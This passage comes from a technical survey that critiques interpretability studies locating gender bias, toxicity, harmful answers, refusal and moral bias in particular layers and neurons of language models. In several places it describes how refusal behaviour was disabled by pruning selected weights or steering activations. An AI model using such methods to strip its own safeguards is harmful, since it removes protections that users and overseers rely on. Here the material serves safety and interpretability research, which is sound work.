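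The studies also tested different outputs. Both looked at the last word, but the important heads of GPT-2 small were at the top of the network when the answer was a pronoun and in the middle when it was a description of what someone was doing. A claim that a layer carries gender bias therefore needs to specify the token and the task, just as a claim about factual recall depends on the token and the kind of prediction.

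### Patching whole layers between styles of writing

In August 2026, Van Koevering and Field published *It's How You Ask*, which examined a less explicit kind of gender cue. Sociolinguists have found that women use hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and expressive adjectives more often than men do. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, once in a style associated with women and once in a style associated with men. For a visa application, the first version begins "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter", and the second begins "Write a cover letter".

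The style associated with women tended to produce simpler text, with the weakest effects for resignation letters. GPT-4's responses to this style were also less formal. Telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made almost no difference.

Van Koevering and Field looked for the layers responsible for the effects of phrasing in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They ran 1,034 pairs of prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations from the women-associated version with those from its partner. They measured how far this changed the model's predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The average was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0–7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that phrasing acts through localisable representations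 in the early layers.

The curve is very flat for a localised effect. The effect at layer 22 was 83% of the maximum, and layers 0–7 hardly differed from one another. In the factual traces, by contrast, the effect at a given token rises and falls steeply with depth.

Replacing a whole layer would produce a flat curve even if no layer had a special role. If an experimenter replaces every vector after one layer, all the later layers receive the second prompt's input and should reproduce that prompt's prediction, as with the answer token in Marín's experiment. The divergence would then equal the difference between the two prompts' predictions wherever the patch was made, and would reflect differences in wording, length and content as well as in gendered style. Causal tracing avoids this by restoring only one token's vector or one type of module at a time.

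The measured curve declines, so the patches can't have worked in exactly this way. The two versions of a request usually have different numbers of tokens, so their vectors cannot all line up. A longer prompt may keep some of its original vectors, including the one used for the prediction, and a patch in a high layer then has fewer layers left in which to affect them. Vectors copied to the wrong position could also disrupt the model regardless of style. A useful control would patch between two rewrites in the *same* style. If the divergence were again around 6, the original result would have little to do with gendered language.

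Van Koevering and Field also trained probes to distinguish the two styles from the average of a prompt's vectors at each layer. Accuracy was 50% for the token embeddings, 96% after the first layer and 99% at its peak (state 5, counting the embeddings as 0). They think this agrees with the patching result. But the two styles use different words. The email prompts averaged about nine hedges in one style and three in the other, so a probe should have done better than chance even on the averaged embeddings. The 50% is hard to explain and may point to a fault in the procedure. The probes could also have learned to recognise artificial writing, since human raters gave the women-associated rewrites 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the others.

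There is somewhat better evidence that the direction found by the probe at layer 5 has a causal role. Adding that direction to the layer 5 activations during generation made the model's own text more hesitant, although adding more of it made the text incoherent. This doesn't show that layer 5 causes the simpler and less formal responses, or that the same change would fail at layer 10 or 15.

### Facts and stereotypes in the same models

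Cai and colleagues traced gender bias in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two of the models in which Meng and colleagues traced facts, so the results can be compared directly. Both teams found an MLP site at the end of the occupation or subject and an attention site at the end of the prompt. In both cases, severing the MLP modules removed the effect of restoring low layers. A model may therefore process "nurse" much as it processes "Space Needle", by adding learned associations to the word and later using attention to select one of them.

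The layers for facts and for bias may not match exactly. Meng and colleagues place the factual site in the middle of GPT-2 XL, while Cai and colleagues place the occupation site at the bottom. The two teams also added noise in different places, so small differences in depth are hard to interpret. In GPT-J the overlap is closer, at least in practice. Cai and colleagues reduced gender bias by editing layers 3–8, the layers that Meng and colleagues had identified for facts.

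That edit barely changed GPT-J's results on seven tests of language, reasoning and general knowledge. Its accuracy went from 56.7% to 56.8% on a test of common-sense knowledge and from 69.1% to 68.6% on a word-prediction test. The method limits changes to the module's other outputs, so this result is partly by design. Still, it means that an edit can change mainly a stereotype even in MLP modules that also take part in other uses of knowledge, since the two can share a layer without sharing the same weights or directions within it. The tests did not include the fact triples used in tracing, so they can't show whether any individual facts changed.

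Some stereotyped predictions don't follow the factual pattern. When Saynova and colleagues traced guesses based on the names of invented people, no position stood out. A model can learn a stable association about a common word like "nurse", as it can about a famous building, but for an invented name it can only use resemblances to other names. Cai and colleagues also chose sentences with an especially strong preference for one pronoun, and strong predictions tend to give clearer traces. Stereotyped predictions may therefore follow the factual pattern mainly when they come from strong associations with familiar words.

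## Interventions that look for toxic and harmful output in particular layers

Two causal studies of toxic and harmful text found the strongest effects at opposite ends of the network. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found them in the first six of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) found them near the top of newer models. The studies used different models, prompts, outcomes and measures, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

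### Tracing a toxic continuation in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing requires a phrase to corrupt and an answer to track. A factual prompt has both, but a prompt that leads to abusive output may have no clear subject to corrupt and has no single correct continuation to track.

Das and colleagues took 1,298 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored below 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API but had 25 continuations that averaged above 0.5. They split each prompt into phrases, scored each one and added noise to the most toxic. They tracked the first token of the toxic continuation instead of a correct answer. They had also tried corrupting the whole prompt, its subject, or its first or last phrase, but considered the most toxic phrase the most intuitive choice.

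The rest of the procedure followed Meng and colleagues. For most prompts, restoration had its largest effect in the first six layers. In one example, "if you grab a woman by the", the first eight MLP modules had the strongest effects. These layers come well before the factual recall site in the same model, where the MLP effect peaked around layer 17.

The trace shows where the model processes information that makes one particular word likely, in this case an offensive one. A clean representation of "grab a woman" restores information about how the sentence might continue, whether politely or not. To link the early layers to toxicity, the team would also have to trace harmless continuations of the same prompts and find a different pattern. This control is especially important in GPT-2 XL because its lowest MLP module has a strong effect on any task. The ten-layer windows probably didn't create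 the early peak, since they tend to make the lowest layers look weaker.

### Editing and deleting at the traced layers

Das and colleagues then edited MLP weights with MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They tried replacing the toxic token with the first word of a harmless continuation and with a canned refusal. They edited the traced layers, random layers from the whole model, or random layers among the lowest 15. The table gives the results for the canned refusal. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text, here the prompts themselves, so lower is better.

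| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One traced layer | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| One random layer | 47.5% | 88.1 |
| One random layer among the lowest 15 | 54.1% | 91.9 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Several random layers among the lowest 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |

The paper's main result, a fall in toxicity from 62.9% to 28.6%, came from editing random layers. Editing the traced layers reduced toxicity much less and raised perplexity about as much. When the target was a harmless first word, toxicity stayed at 57–59% under every strategy except editing several random layers, which lowered it to 45.8%.

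Some of the advantage of editing random layers came from damaging the text. After one such edit, the model kept repeating "provocative prompts", words apparently picked up from the canned refusal. That text contains nothing toxic for a classifier to flag. On a sample of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 rated the coherence of continuations at an average of 2.73 after edits to random layers and 3.29 after edits to the traced ones.

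Deletion instead lowers the probability of the toxic token without specifying a replacement, and a penalty discourages other changes to the model's predictions. On the same 100 prompts, deletion did better than editing on all three measures.

| Change | Layers | Toxic continuations | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Traced | 31.3% | 3.29 | 105.6 |
| Edit | Random among the lowest 15 | 27.3% | 3.19 | 133.0 |
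| Delete | Traced | 22.3% | 3.82 | 102.4 |
| Delete | Random among the lowest 15 | 19.4% | 3.69 | 125.9 |

(Das and colleagues don't give the unedited model's toxicity on these 100 prompts, so the percentages can't be compared with the 62.9% above.)

They conclude that tracing helps identify where to delete, because deleting at the traced layers gives a better balance between toxicity and fluency. The evidence for this is modest. Deleting at random low layers removed slightly more toxicity, and the traced layers are among the lowest 15, so the comparison provides little information about the rest of the model. The team also didn't test whether the changes carried over to other prompts. The interventions show that altering low MLP modules can suppress particular continuations, but their success doesn't establish that the model stored those continuations specifically in the first six layers.

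### Exchanging a harmful request for a harmless one

Ganguli and Moraffah worked with pairs of requests that differ in a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one for a tutorial on making a book. They ran the harmful request, replaced one component's activations with those from the harmless request, and compared the resulting predictions for the next token:

D(P, Q) = sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over every token w in the vocabulary

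IE = D(harmful run, harmless run) − D(patched run, harmless run)

To take invented numbers, if the distance between the two runs starts at 1.20 and the patch reduces it to 1.05, the indirect effect (IE) is 0.15. A negative effect means that the patch moved the prediction further from the one for the harmless request. The largest possible distance is 2.

They tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Two were instruction-tuned, although the paper's text and figures differ on whether the second was the 1-billion-parameter or the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The components, or mediators, were whole layers, attention modules, MLP modules, small blocks of values in the MLP modules, and groups of tokens.

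Patching whole layers had almost no effect in the middle of the network, a positive effect in the late layers and a negative one in the last layer. For the bomb and book pair in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect was 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22, 0.13 at layer 24 and −0.08 at layer 27. Most attention modules had effects near zero, apart from negative ones in the first and last layers. The effects of late MLP modules varied a good deal between models:

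| Model | Approximate effect of late MLP modules |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.01 |

Ganguli and Moraffah propose that early layers detect whether a request is harmful, late MLP modules signal whether to comply, and a small set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate. They attribute harmful output to failures in the late MLP modules. The evidence for the gate is particularly weak. Patching small blocks of neurons had effects of around 0.0001, and most models had no statistically significant peak in any layer. Ganguli and Moraffah take this as a sign that very few neurons are responsible, but it fits better with a computation spread over many neurons. If a few neurons controlled the output, patching the blocks that contain them should have had an unusually large effect.

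The whole-layer results have a more basic problem, which also affected Van Koevering and Field's experiment. If two requests have the same number of tokens, replacing every token's vector after any layer with the one from the harmless run should reduce the distance to that run to zero. The bomb and book requests differ in a single noun and probably have the same length, yet the last layer had a negative effect. Perhaps the code replaced only what each layer adds to the residual stream, or misaligned the tokens. Van Koevering and Field found the opposite pattern, with the largest effects in early layers, although in both experiments the effect should have been the same at every layer.

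The predicted words also look wrong. For the bomb request, the model's most probable next token was "calor", which changed to "shelter" after patches at layers 22 and 24. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the change as the model getting past its safeguards, but neither word is a likely start to a refusal or a tutorial, so it is hard to see the change as compliance.

They also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version protected by AdaSteer, a defence that adjusts activations as the model runs. The average effect over all layers fell from 0.0119 to 0.0007, which they interpret as resistance to internal disturbance. The effect would also shrink if the defence made the model respond more similarly to both requests, since there would be less distance to close. Adding a "harmless" direction to the three layers with the largest effects improved the model's defence by about 4%, but without the same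 test on other layers, this doesn't show that the late layers matter more than others.

### Model age and safety training

Age alone is unlikely to explain the conflict, even though GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and had no safety training, while some of the newer models learned to refuse harmful requests. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for toxicity in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and also had no safety training. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's activations, then searched the MLP modules for value vectors that point in a similar direction. The seven vectors they list as examples promote insults and obscenities, and all are in layers 12–19. Subtracting one of the layer 19 vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

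This search favours upper layers because it looks for vectors that resemble a pattern in the last layer. It could miss an early module that encodes an insult in a form that later modules have to convert. The result still shows, by at least one method, that an old model without safety training can have toxic associations in its upper half. Among newer models, *Where Does Toxicity Live?* reports high activation or gradient scores for toxicity in early layers of Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama but in late layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

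Safety training might still change where effects appear. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to prefer harmless continuations using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred texts relative to rejected ones. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Instead, small shifts across the network made the model activate them less. Tracing the trained model might therefore point to layers that reduce this activation.

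In Ganguli and Moraffah's study, late MLP effects were larger in the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama than in its base version, but about equal in the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The Qwen comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of safety training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that larger Qwen2.5 base models already refuse some harmful requests, which suggests that they had received some safety training.

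### A toxic word, a refusal and a harmful answer

Das and colleagues measured the probability of one toxic word, while Ganguli and Moraffah measured the whole distribution for the first token of a response, where a safety-trained model often begins to refuse. Ganguli and Moraffah's measure counts a patch as having a positive effect if it moves the model from refusing a bomb request towards answering a book request, even though neither response is harmful. It can also count a patch that changes only the topic. The late layers in their study may therefore matter for how a response begins rather than for producing harmful instructions.

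Orgad and colleagues measured refusals and harmful answers separately in three safety-trained models. They scored each weight by how much it supported a behaviour, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, sparing those that mattered most for ordinary tasks. Removing only 0.0005–0.001% of all weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even with refusal disabled. They then asked whether removing only the selected weights in a run of consecutive layers would have the same effect.

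| Model | Layers sufficient to remove refusal | Layers sufficient to impair harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | 11–15 | 2–17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (48 layers) | 24–29 | No half of the model or less |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (64 layers) | 40–46 | No half of the model or less |

The unpruned Llama model scored 0.67 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the selected weights from every layer lowered this to 0.35. Removing them only from layers 2–17, half of the network, lowered it to 0.32, but removing them from the best eight-layer range within that half lowered it only to 0.61. Refusal could thus depend on a narrow band of layers while harmful answers depend on weights throughout much of the network.

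The two searches are not quite equivalent, because the team's method for refusal was different and removes far more weights. A narrow range of layers might be enough partly because it contains so many weights. Still, these results are evidence against attributing harmful answers to either the first or the last few layers. They also make the choice of outcome a serious explanation for the conflict, since the two behaviours were distributed differently across layers even within one model.

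Orgad and colleagues found that safety training also affects this organisation. They compared checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training, disabling refusal and allowing a loss of at most 5 percentage points on a trivia test. Removing weights reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 83.1% after DPO. The weights behind harmful answers had become easier to separate from those behind other abilities, though this comparison doesn't show that they moved to different layers.

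### Where in the prompt the effect appears

Das and colleagues corrupted a phrase inside the prompt, so the early MLP effects probably reflect processing at or near that phrase. When Ganguli and Moraffah patched groups of tokens, patching the last quarter of the prompt had by far the largest effects, mainly in late layers. Factual recall is divided in the same way, with one site at the subject and another at the end of the prompt.

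As in the factual traces, late layers are bound to matter at the final token. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found a similar pattern for false beliefs that a model acquired through training on misleading text. It patched only the final prompt position, and the patches had little effect in early layers and progressively more in later ones. In its 3-billion-parameter model, the effect peaked at layers 29–36.

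Different final tokens can also carry different information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of a user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that chat models add. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, they put activations from harmful requests that the model refused in one group and those from harmless requests that it answered in another. They then checked which group the exceptions resembled. Harmful requests that the model had answered mostly resembled the refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled the answered harmless ones at the end of the whole prompt.

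Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between harmfulness and refusal by asking the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. At the end of the prompt, the refusal signal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The last quarter of the prompt in Ganguli and Moraffah's grouping could include both positions, so the grouping cannot separate a judgement of harmfulness from a decision to refuse.

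Position can't explain their whole-layer curve, however, because those patches replaced the activations at every token.

### Early representation and late commitment

Both studies could be partly right if early layers represent an offensive phrase or a dangerous request and late layers turn that representation into a word or a decision. Ganguli and Moraffah favour this kind of account. Their evidence for the early stage is that patching the first attention module had a negative effect. This shows only that the patch moved the prediction away from the harmless one, not what the module had represented. Das and colleagues found early effects but report no severing test, so they can't tell whether later MLP modules had to process the restored information.

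Neither study is enough to distinguish between these explanations, because each measures only one outcome. Ganguli and Moraffah can compare base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, and one group of tokens with another. Das and colleagues can also compare tokens, but only in one model, which had no safety training.

A decisive study would use one model, such as OLMo-3, with checkpoints from before and after safety training. At each checkpoint, it would measure how a toxic word scores against a harmless alternative, the probability of refusing, and the probability of a complete harmful answer. Experimenters would patch one token and one type of module at a time at the offensive or dangerous phrase, the end of the request, and the end of the prompt. Patching between two harmless requests would show how much of the effect comes from a change of topic. As a check on the code, replacing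 a whole layer should give full recovery at every depth.

If safety training caused the conflict, the important layers would shift between checkpoints even with the outcome and token held fixed. If the outcome caused it, a toxic word and a harmful answer would depend on different layers at the same checkpoint and token. If token position caused it, the difference would mostly disappear once both outcomes were measured at the same token. If the model forms a representation early and commits to an output late, both outcomes would show effects in early layers at the phrase and in late layers at the end of the prompt, and freezing the later modules would remove the effect of restoring the early ones.

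## Scoring layers and neurons by their activations

To score layers and neurons by their activations, the experimenter runs the model normally on two kinds of text, such as toxic and neutral prompts, records the activations, and calculates which layers or neurons respond most differently. This usually takes much less computing than patching, which needs at least one extra run of the model for every layer, module or token position it tests. But a high score is only a reason to test a component, and a small change in the formula can reverse the ranking.

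### Differences between average activations

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Himanshu Beniwal and Mayank Singh average each activation over the tokens in a set of toxic prompts, do the same for neutral prompts, and add up the absolute differences in each layer:

S = sum of |T(i) − N(i)| over every neuron i in the layer

T(i) and N(i) are a neuron's average activations on toxic and neutral prompts. Beniwal and Singh score attention and MLP modules separately, and use "neuron" to mean one number in a module's output.

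They also calculate how much of S comes from the tenth of neurons with the largest differences. If every neuron differed by the same amount, this share would be 10%. If the differences were random noise with a normal distribution around zero, it would be about 26%, so a share above 10% doesn't necessarily mean that a few neurons specialise in toxicity.

The sizes of the activations also affect S. The table shows an invented model with three neurons per layer.

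| Layer | Neutral averages | Toxic averages | S | S divided by the neutral total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.8, 1, 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 3 = 0.30 |
| 20 | 10, 10, 10 | 11, 11, 11 | 3 | 3 / 30 = 0.10 |

Layer 20 responds to toxicity more than three times as strongly as layer 3 by the raw score, but only a third as strongly when the response is measured relative to the normal size of the activations.

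Another correction divides each difference by the neuron's standard deviation, which measures how much its activation varies from one prompt to the next. If the standard deviation is 2 for the first neuron in layer 3 and 0.5 for the neurons in layer 20, the largest standardised difference in layer 3 is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, while the difference for every neuron in layer 20 is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so layer 20 comes first again. This correction measures how easily an observer could tell a toxic prompt from a neutral one, whereas the first gives the change as a share of the usual activation.

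Noise also increases S. Absolute differences can't cancel out, so even two random samples of neutral prompts would give every layer a score above zero. Scoring two halves of the neutral set against each other would show how much of S to expect by chance.

### Toxic prompts in five models

Beniwal and Singh applied their score to Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-2 and TinyLlama, which have 1 to 3 billion parameters. They took 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts from each of two datasets, RealToxicityPrompts and ParaDetox. They divided RealToxicityPrompts at a toxicity score of 0.5, so its toxic and neutral prompts can differ in topic. ParaDetox pairs toxic sentences with neutral versions that keep the meaning.

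In Qwen2.5, MLP modules scored high in the last layers and particularly high in layers 1–5. In Phi-2, both attention and MLP modules scored high in the early layers, but in the late layers it was mainly the MLP modules. Gemma was similar in the early layers, but in its late layers the attention modules scored higher. The Qwen2.5 result comes from ParaDetox and the other two from RealToxicityPrompts, so the datasets may explain some of the variation. Beniwal and Singh conclude that early MLP layers encode a disproportionate share of toxicity, although they say the location varies between models.

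The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. MLP modules could score higher than attention modules only because their outputs are larger, since the formula doesn't correct for size. The scores also measure how a model processes toxic prompts, not how it generates toxic text. A sentence in ParaDetox and its neutral version differ mainly in the offensive words, so an early module that distinguished a swear word from a polite one would score highly even if the model's replies were always polite.

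To test the selected layers, Beniwal and Singh multiplied their outputs by a factor below 1 while the model generated text. They report an average reduction in toxicity of 25%, with little loss of fluency apart from one failure in Llama-3.2-3B. Their perplexity measurements make the fluency claim hard to accept. Llama's perplexity rose from about 13 to 135 under the strongest setting, but it also rose from about 14 to 139 under a setting they describe as avoiding the problem. For Gemma, the unmodified model's perplexity on ParaDetox ranged from 7.65 to 32.46 across comparisons, so a small change after the intervention is weak evidence that fluency was preserved.

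They don't compare the selected layers with random ones. That comparison matters because Das and colleagues found that editing random layers of GPT-2 XL reduced toxicity more than editing the layers selected by causal tracing.

### Moral judgements before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) used a similar score to study the Knobe effect, people's tendency to judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a beneficial one, even when the person responsible cared about neither. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally he caused the deaths, from 0 to 10.

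The team used 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with beneficial ones. They measured bias as the average rating for the harmful scenarios minus the average for the beneficial ones.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with the most effective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

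For comparison, an earlier study of 22 people found a gap of 3.15 on a selection of the same scenarios.

To locate the bias, Raimondi and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt over each group of scenarios and took the absolute difference:

d(l) = |average for harmful scenarios − average for beneficial scenarios|

They calculated this for every number in the residual stream after each layer l. The differences were small throughout the pretrained models but large in the middle to late layers of the fine-tuned ones. Running the same prompts through both versions is a good control, because any model might represent harm and benefit differently without being biased. But a difference that first appears in layer 10 can remain in the residual stream at layer 20. A model about to answer "8" instead of "6" will also have different late-layer activations at the last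 token, wherever the judgement was formed.

In the patching check, Raimondi and colleagues copied the residual stream after one layer of the pretrained model into the fine-tuned model, which then finished the computation. The table's last column shows the result for the layer that worked best. They conclude that the bias is localised and that patching a single critical layer removes it.

Patching Llama at layer 11 in effect replaces all the fine-tuned model's layers up to that point with the pretrained model's layers. If the gap disappears, it may have depended on a change that fine-tuning made at layer 11 or any layer below it, or the upper layers may not work normally with activations from another model.

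The result also fits poorly with the activation scores. To test whether patched models kept their general abilities, the team chose layer 11 for Llama, layer 15 for Mistral and layer 19 for Gemma. Little bias remained with the patch at these layers, which are all below or near the middle of the network. If fine-tuning had created the bias only in later layers, the patch would have left those layers in place, and they should still have produced it.

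Other measurements suggest the patch undoes fine-tuning generally. In Mistral, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, closer to the pretrained model's 42.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 53.4% to 59.3%, almost the pretrained model's 59.5%. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, which Raimondi and colleagues cite as evidence that the patch is precise. Replacing only what one layer adds to the residual stream would be a better test of that layer.

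### Ratios between kinds of sentence

Alex D'Souza looked for neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to stereotypes in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). If a neuron's activations on the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated words for a StereoSet sentence are s, a and u, its score is

R = 0.5 × (s / a) + 0.5 × (s / u)

D'Souza included the unrelated word so that the score would not just measure surprise, then averaged R over the sentences about each target group. R has an advantage over S because a ratio removes differences in scale. But the ratio fails when an activation is negative or close to zero, as four invented neurons show.

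| Neuron | s | a | u | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 101 |
| C | −4 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Neuron B has by far the highest score, although its activation hardly changes. Neuron C gets the same score as neuron A, although the stereotype lowers its activation instead of raising it. Neuron D has the largest increase of the four but the lowest score.

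The median score was around 1 for attention outputs and around 2 for MLP outputs, but one number in the MLP output of layer 7 scored 707,766. D'Souza suggests that ratios this large may indicate highly specialised "bias neurons", but near-zero denominators could also explain them.

Chance can also produce such ratios. The search involved about 39 million ratios, two for each combination of 9,216 MLP outputs and 2,106 sets of sentences. If the activations were independent and normally distributed around zero, about 17 of these ratios would exceed 707,766. This is only a rough comparison, because real activations in similar sentences aren't independent and averaging over sentences makes extreme scores rarer. But ratios of this kind have no finite mean, so averaging more of them doesn't produce a stable score.

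The 200 highest-scoring attention outputs were spread over all 12 layers, with the most (30) in layer 0. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were also in every layer, with the most (33) in layer 4. An even spread would put about 17 in each layer.

D'Souza then set the top 100 numbers of each type, including the embeddings, to zero one at a time. This reduced the likelihood of the stereotyped sentence by 0.01–0.03% on average, but increased it in 41–51% of cases. The largest reduction is given as 2.38% in one part of the paper and 0.71% in another. D'Souza concludes that the model represents stereotypes redundantly, across many neurons. That may be true, but we would expect the same result if the ratio had mostly selected ordinary neurons.

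### Gradients and knowledge neurons

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes. Zhang and colleagues present gradient scores as approximations to interventions. For a small change, the effect on the output is roughly the gradient multiplied by the size of the change. The approximation can be poor for a large change, such as switching a neuron off. If the answer is already almost certain, the gradient may be close to zero even though that certainty depends on the neuron.

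Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient while the activation rises from zero to its normal value. Dai and others used the method in 2022 to find "knowledge neurons", meaning MLP neurons that contribute strongly to the model's answer about a fact. Their score is

A(h) = h × average of ∂P/∂h as the activation goes from 0 to h

where h is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer and ∂P/∂h is the gradient. In practice, researchers calculate the gradient at a series of evenly spaced steps and take the average.

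Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 2, and that the probability of "Seattle" is 0.10 with the neuron at 0, 0.88 at 1 and 0.90 at 2 (invented numbers). The gradient at 2 is small because the curve has flattened, but the average gradient from 0 to 2 is (0.90 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.40. The score is the activation times this average, 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, which equals the probability lost by switching the neuron off. The score always equals the effect of a single-neuron knockout when only one neuron changes. An experimenter can also scale all the neurons in a layer together and score them in one series of runs. Their scores then add up to the effect of switching off the whole group.

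Multiplying the gradient by the activation also makes the score independent of the neuron's scale. If a developer multiplied a neuron's activation by ten and divided its outgoing weights by ten, the model's output would not change. A difference between average activations would grow tenfold, but the gradient would shrink to a tenth, so its product with the activation would stay the same.

A neuron's normal activation on uninformative text may not be zero, so zero isn't always a sensible starting point. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) start instead from the neuron's activation after they replace one word of the question with a mask or end-of-text token. They repeat this for each word and add up the results. They then divide each neuron's score by the total for its layer, so the final scores can be used to compare neurons within a layer but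 not to compare the importance of different layers.

Single-neuron scores can also miss neurons when the model represents a fact more than once. Chen and colleagues describe "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where suppressing either of two groups alone has little effect on the answer, but suppressing both loses the fact. Because even ten candidate neurons have 1,024 possible subsets, Chen and colleagues tested only pairs and could have missed larger groups. A list of individually important neurons may therefore leave out much of what the model uses. Researchers have edited high-scoring neurons to test whether they store the fact at all.

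### Knowledge neurons for recognising bias

In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to questions about bias. One question is "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", and the expected answer is "No". Others are about whether believing that one race is better at problem-solving is a form of racial bias, and the expected answer is "Yes". The researchers combined 25 abilities or traits with three question types and three categories (gender, race and religion) to make 225 questions, although 45 were enough.

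They kept a neuron if its score passed a set fraction of the highest score in the model on at least a set share of the questions. They then multiplied the activations of these neurons by a constant greater than 1, rather than switching them off. They hypothesised that a model often detects bias while still producing it, so strengthening the detection should make its output fairer.

The experiments covered Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. On StereoSet's two-sentence gender items, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale that combines balance with language ability, where 1 is ideal. Some scores fell, including Qwen3-4B's on the two-sentence race items, from 0.74 to 0.72. Accuracy on four reasoning tests changed by less than 4 percentage points in every model. Strengthening the same number of random neurons worked much less well, so the gains depended on which neurons were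 chosen.

It is less clear that the selected neurons encode knowledge of *bias*. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, and neurons score higher if they make the expected word more likely, so some may promote "yes" or "no" after any question. Neurons selected with race questions improved the gender score slightly more than those selected with gender questions (0.855 and 0.840). Pan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of general bias knowledge, but it would also fit neurons whose role is broader than bias. Selecting neurons with yes-or-no questions about geography, for example, would help distinguish these explanations.

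The outcome measure is also a problem because it treats equal preference as ideal. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B originally gave a probability of 84% to a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to him looking for a car to steal. After the intervention, both were at about 50%. The measure counts this as an improvement, although the criminal stereotype had become more than four times as likely. Anything that weakened the model's preferences between plausible sentences could improve such a score. The stable results on reasoning tests are evidence against a general weakening, but not against one confined to this type of choice.

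### Gradient scores for toxicity

Beniwal and Singh also ranked layers by gradient, using 1,000 samples from ParaDetox. For each text, they calculated the entropy of the next-token prediction,

H = −sum of p × log p over the vocabulary,

which is high when the model is uncertain. They measured the size of the gradient of −H at each layer, and subtracted the average for neutral texts from the average for toxic ones.

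| Model | Highest-scoring MLP layers | Highest-scoring attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (22 layers) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 19–23 | 19–23 |

The formula measures the model's certainty and has no term for toxicity. A layer scores highly if small changes to it affect certainty more in toxic text than in neutral text, which could happen because insults are more or less predictable than polite wording. Because the score uses the gradient without multiplying by the activation, it also tends to favour layers with small activations, whereas S favours layers with large ones. Either effect might help explain why MLP and attention modules have such similar rankings in each model.

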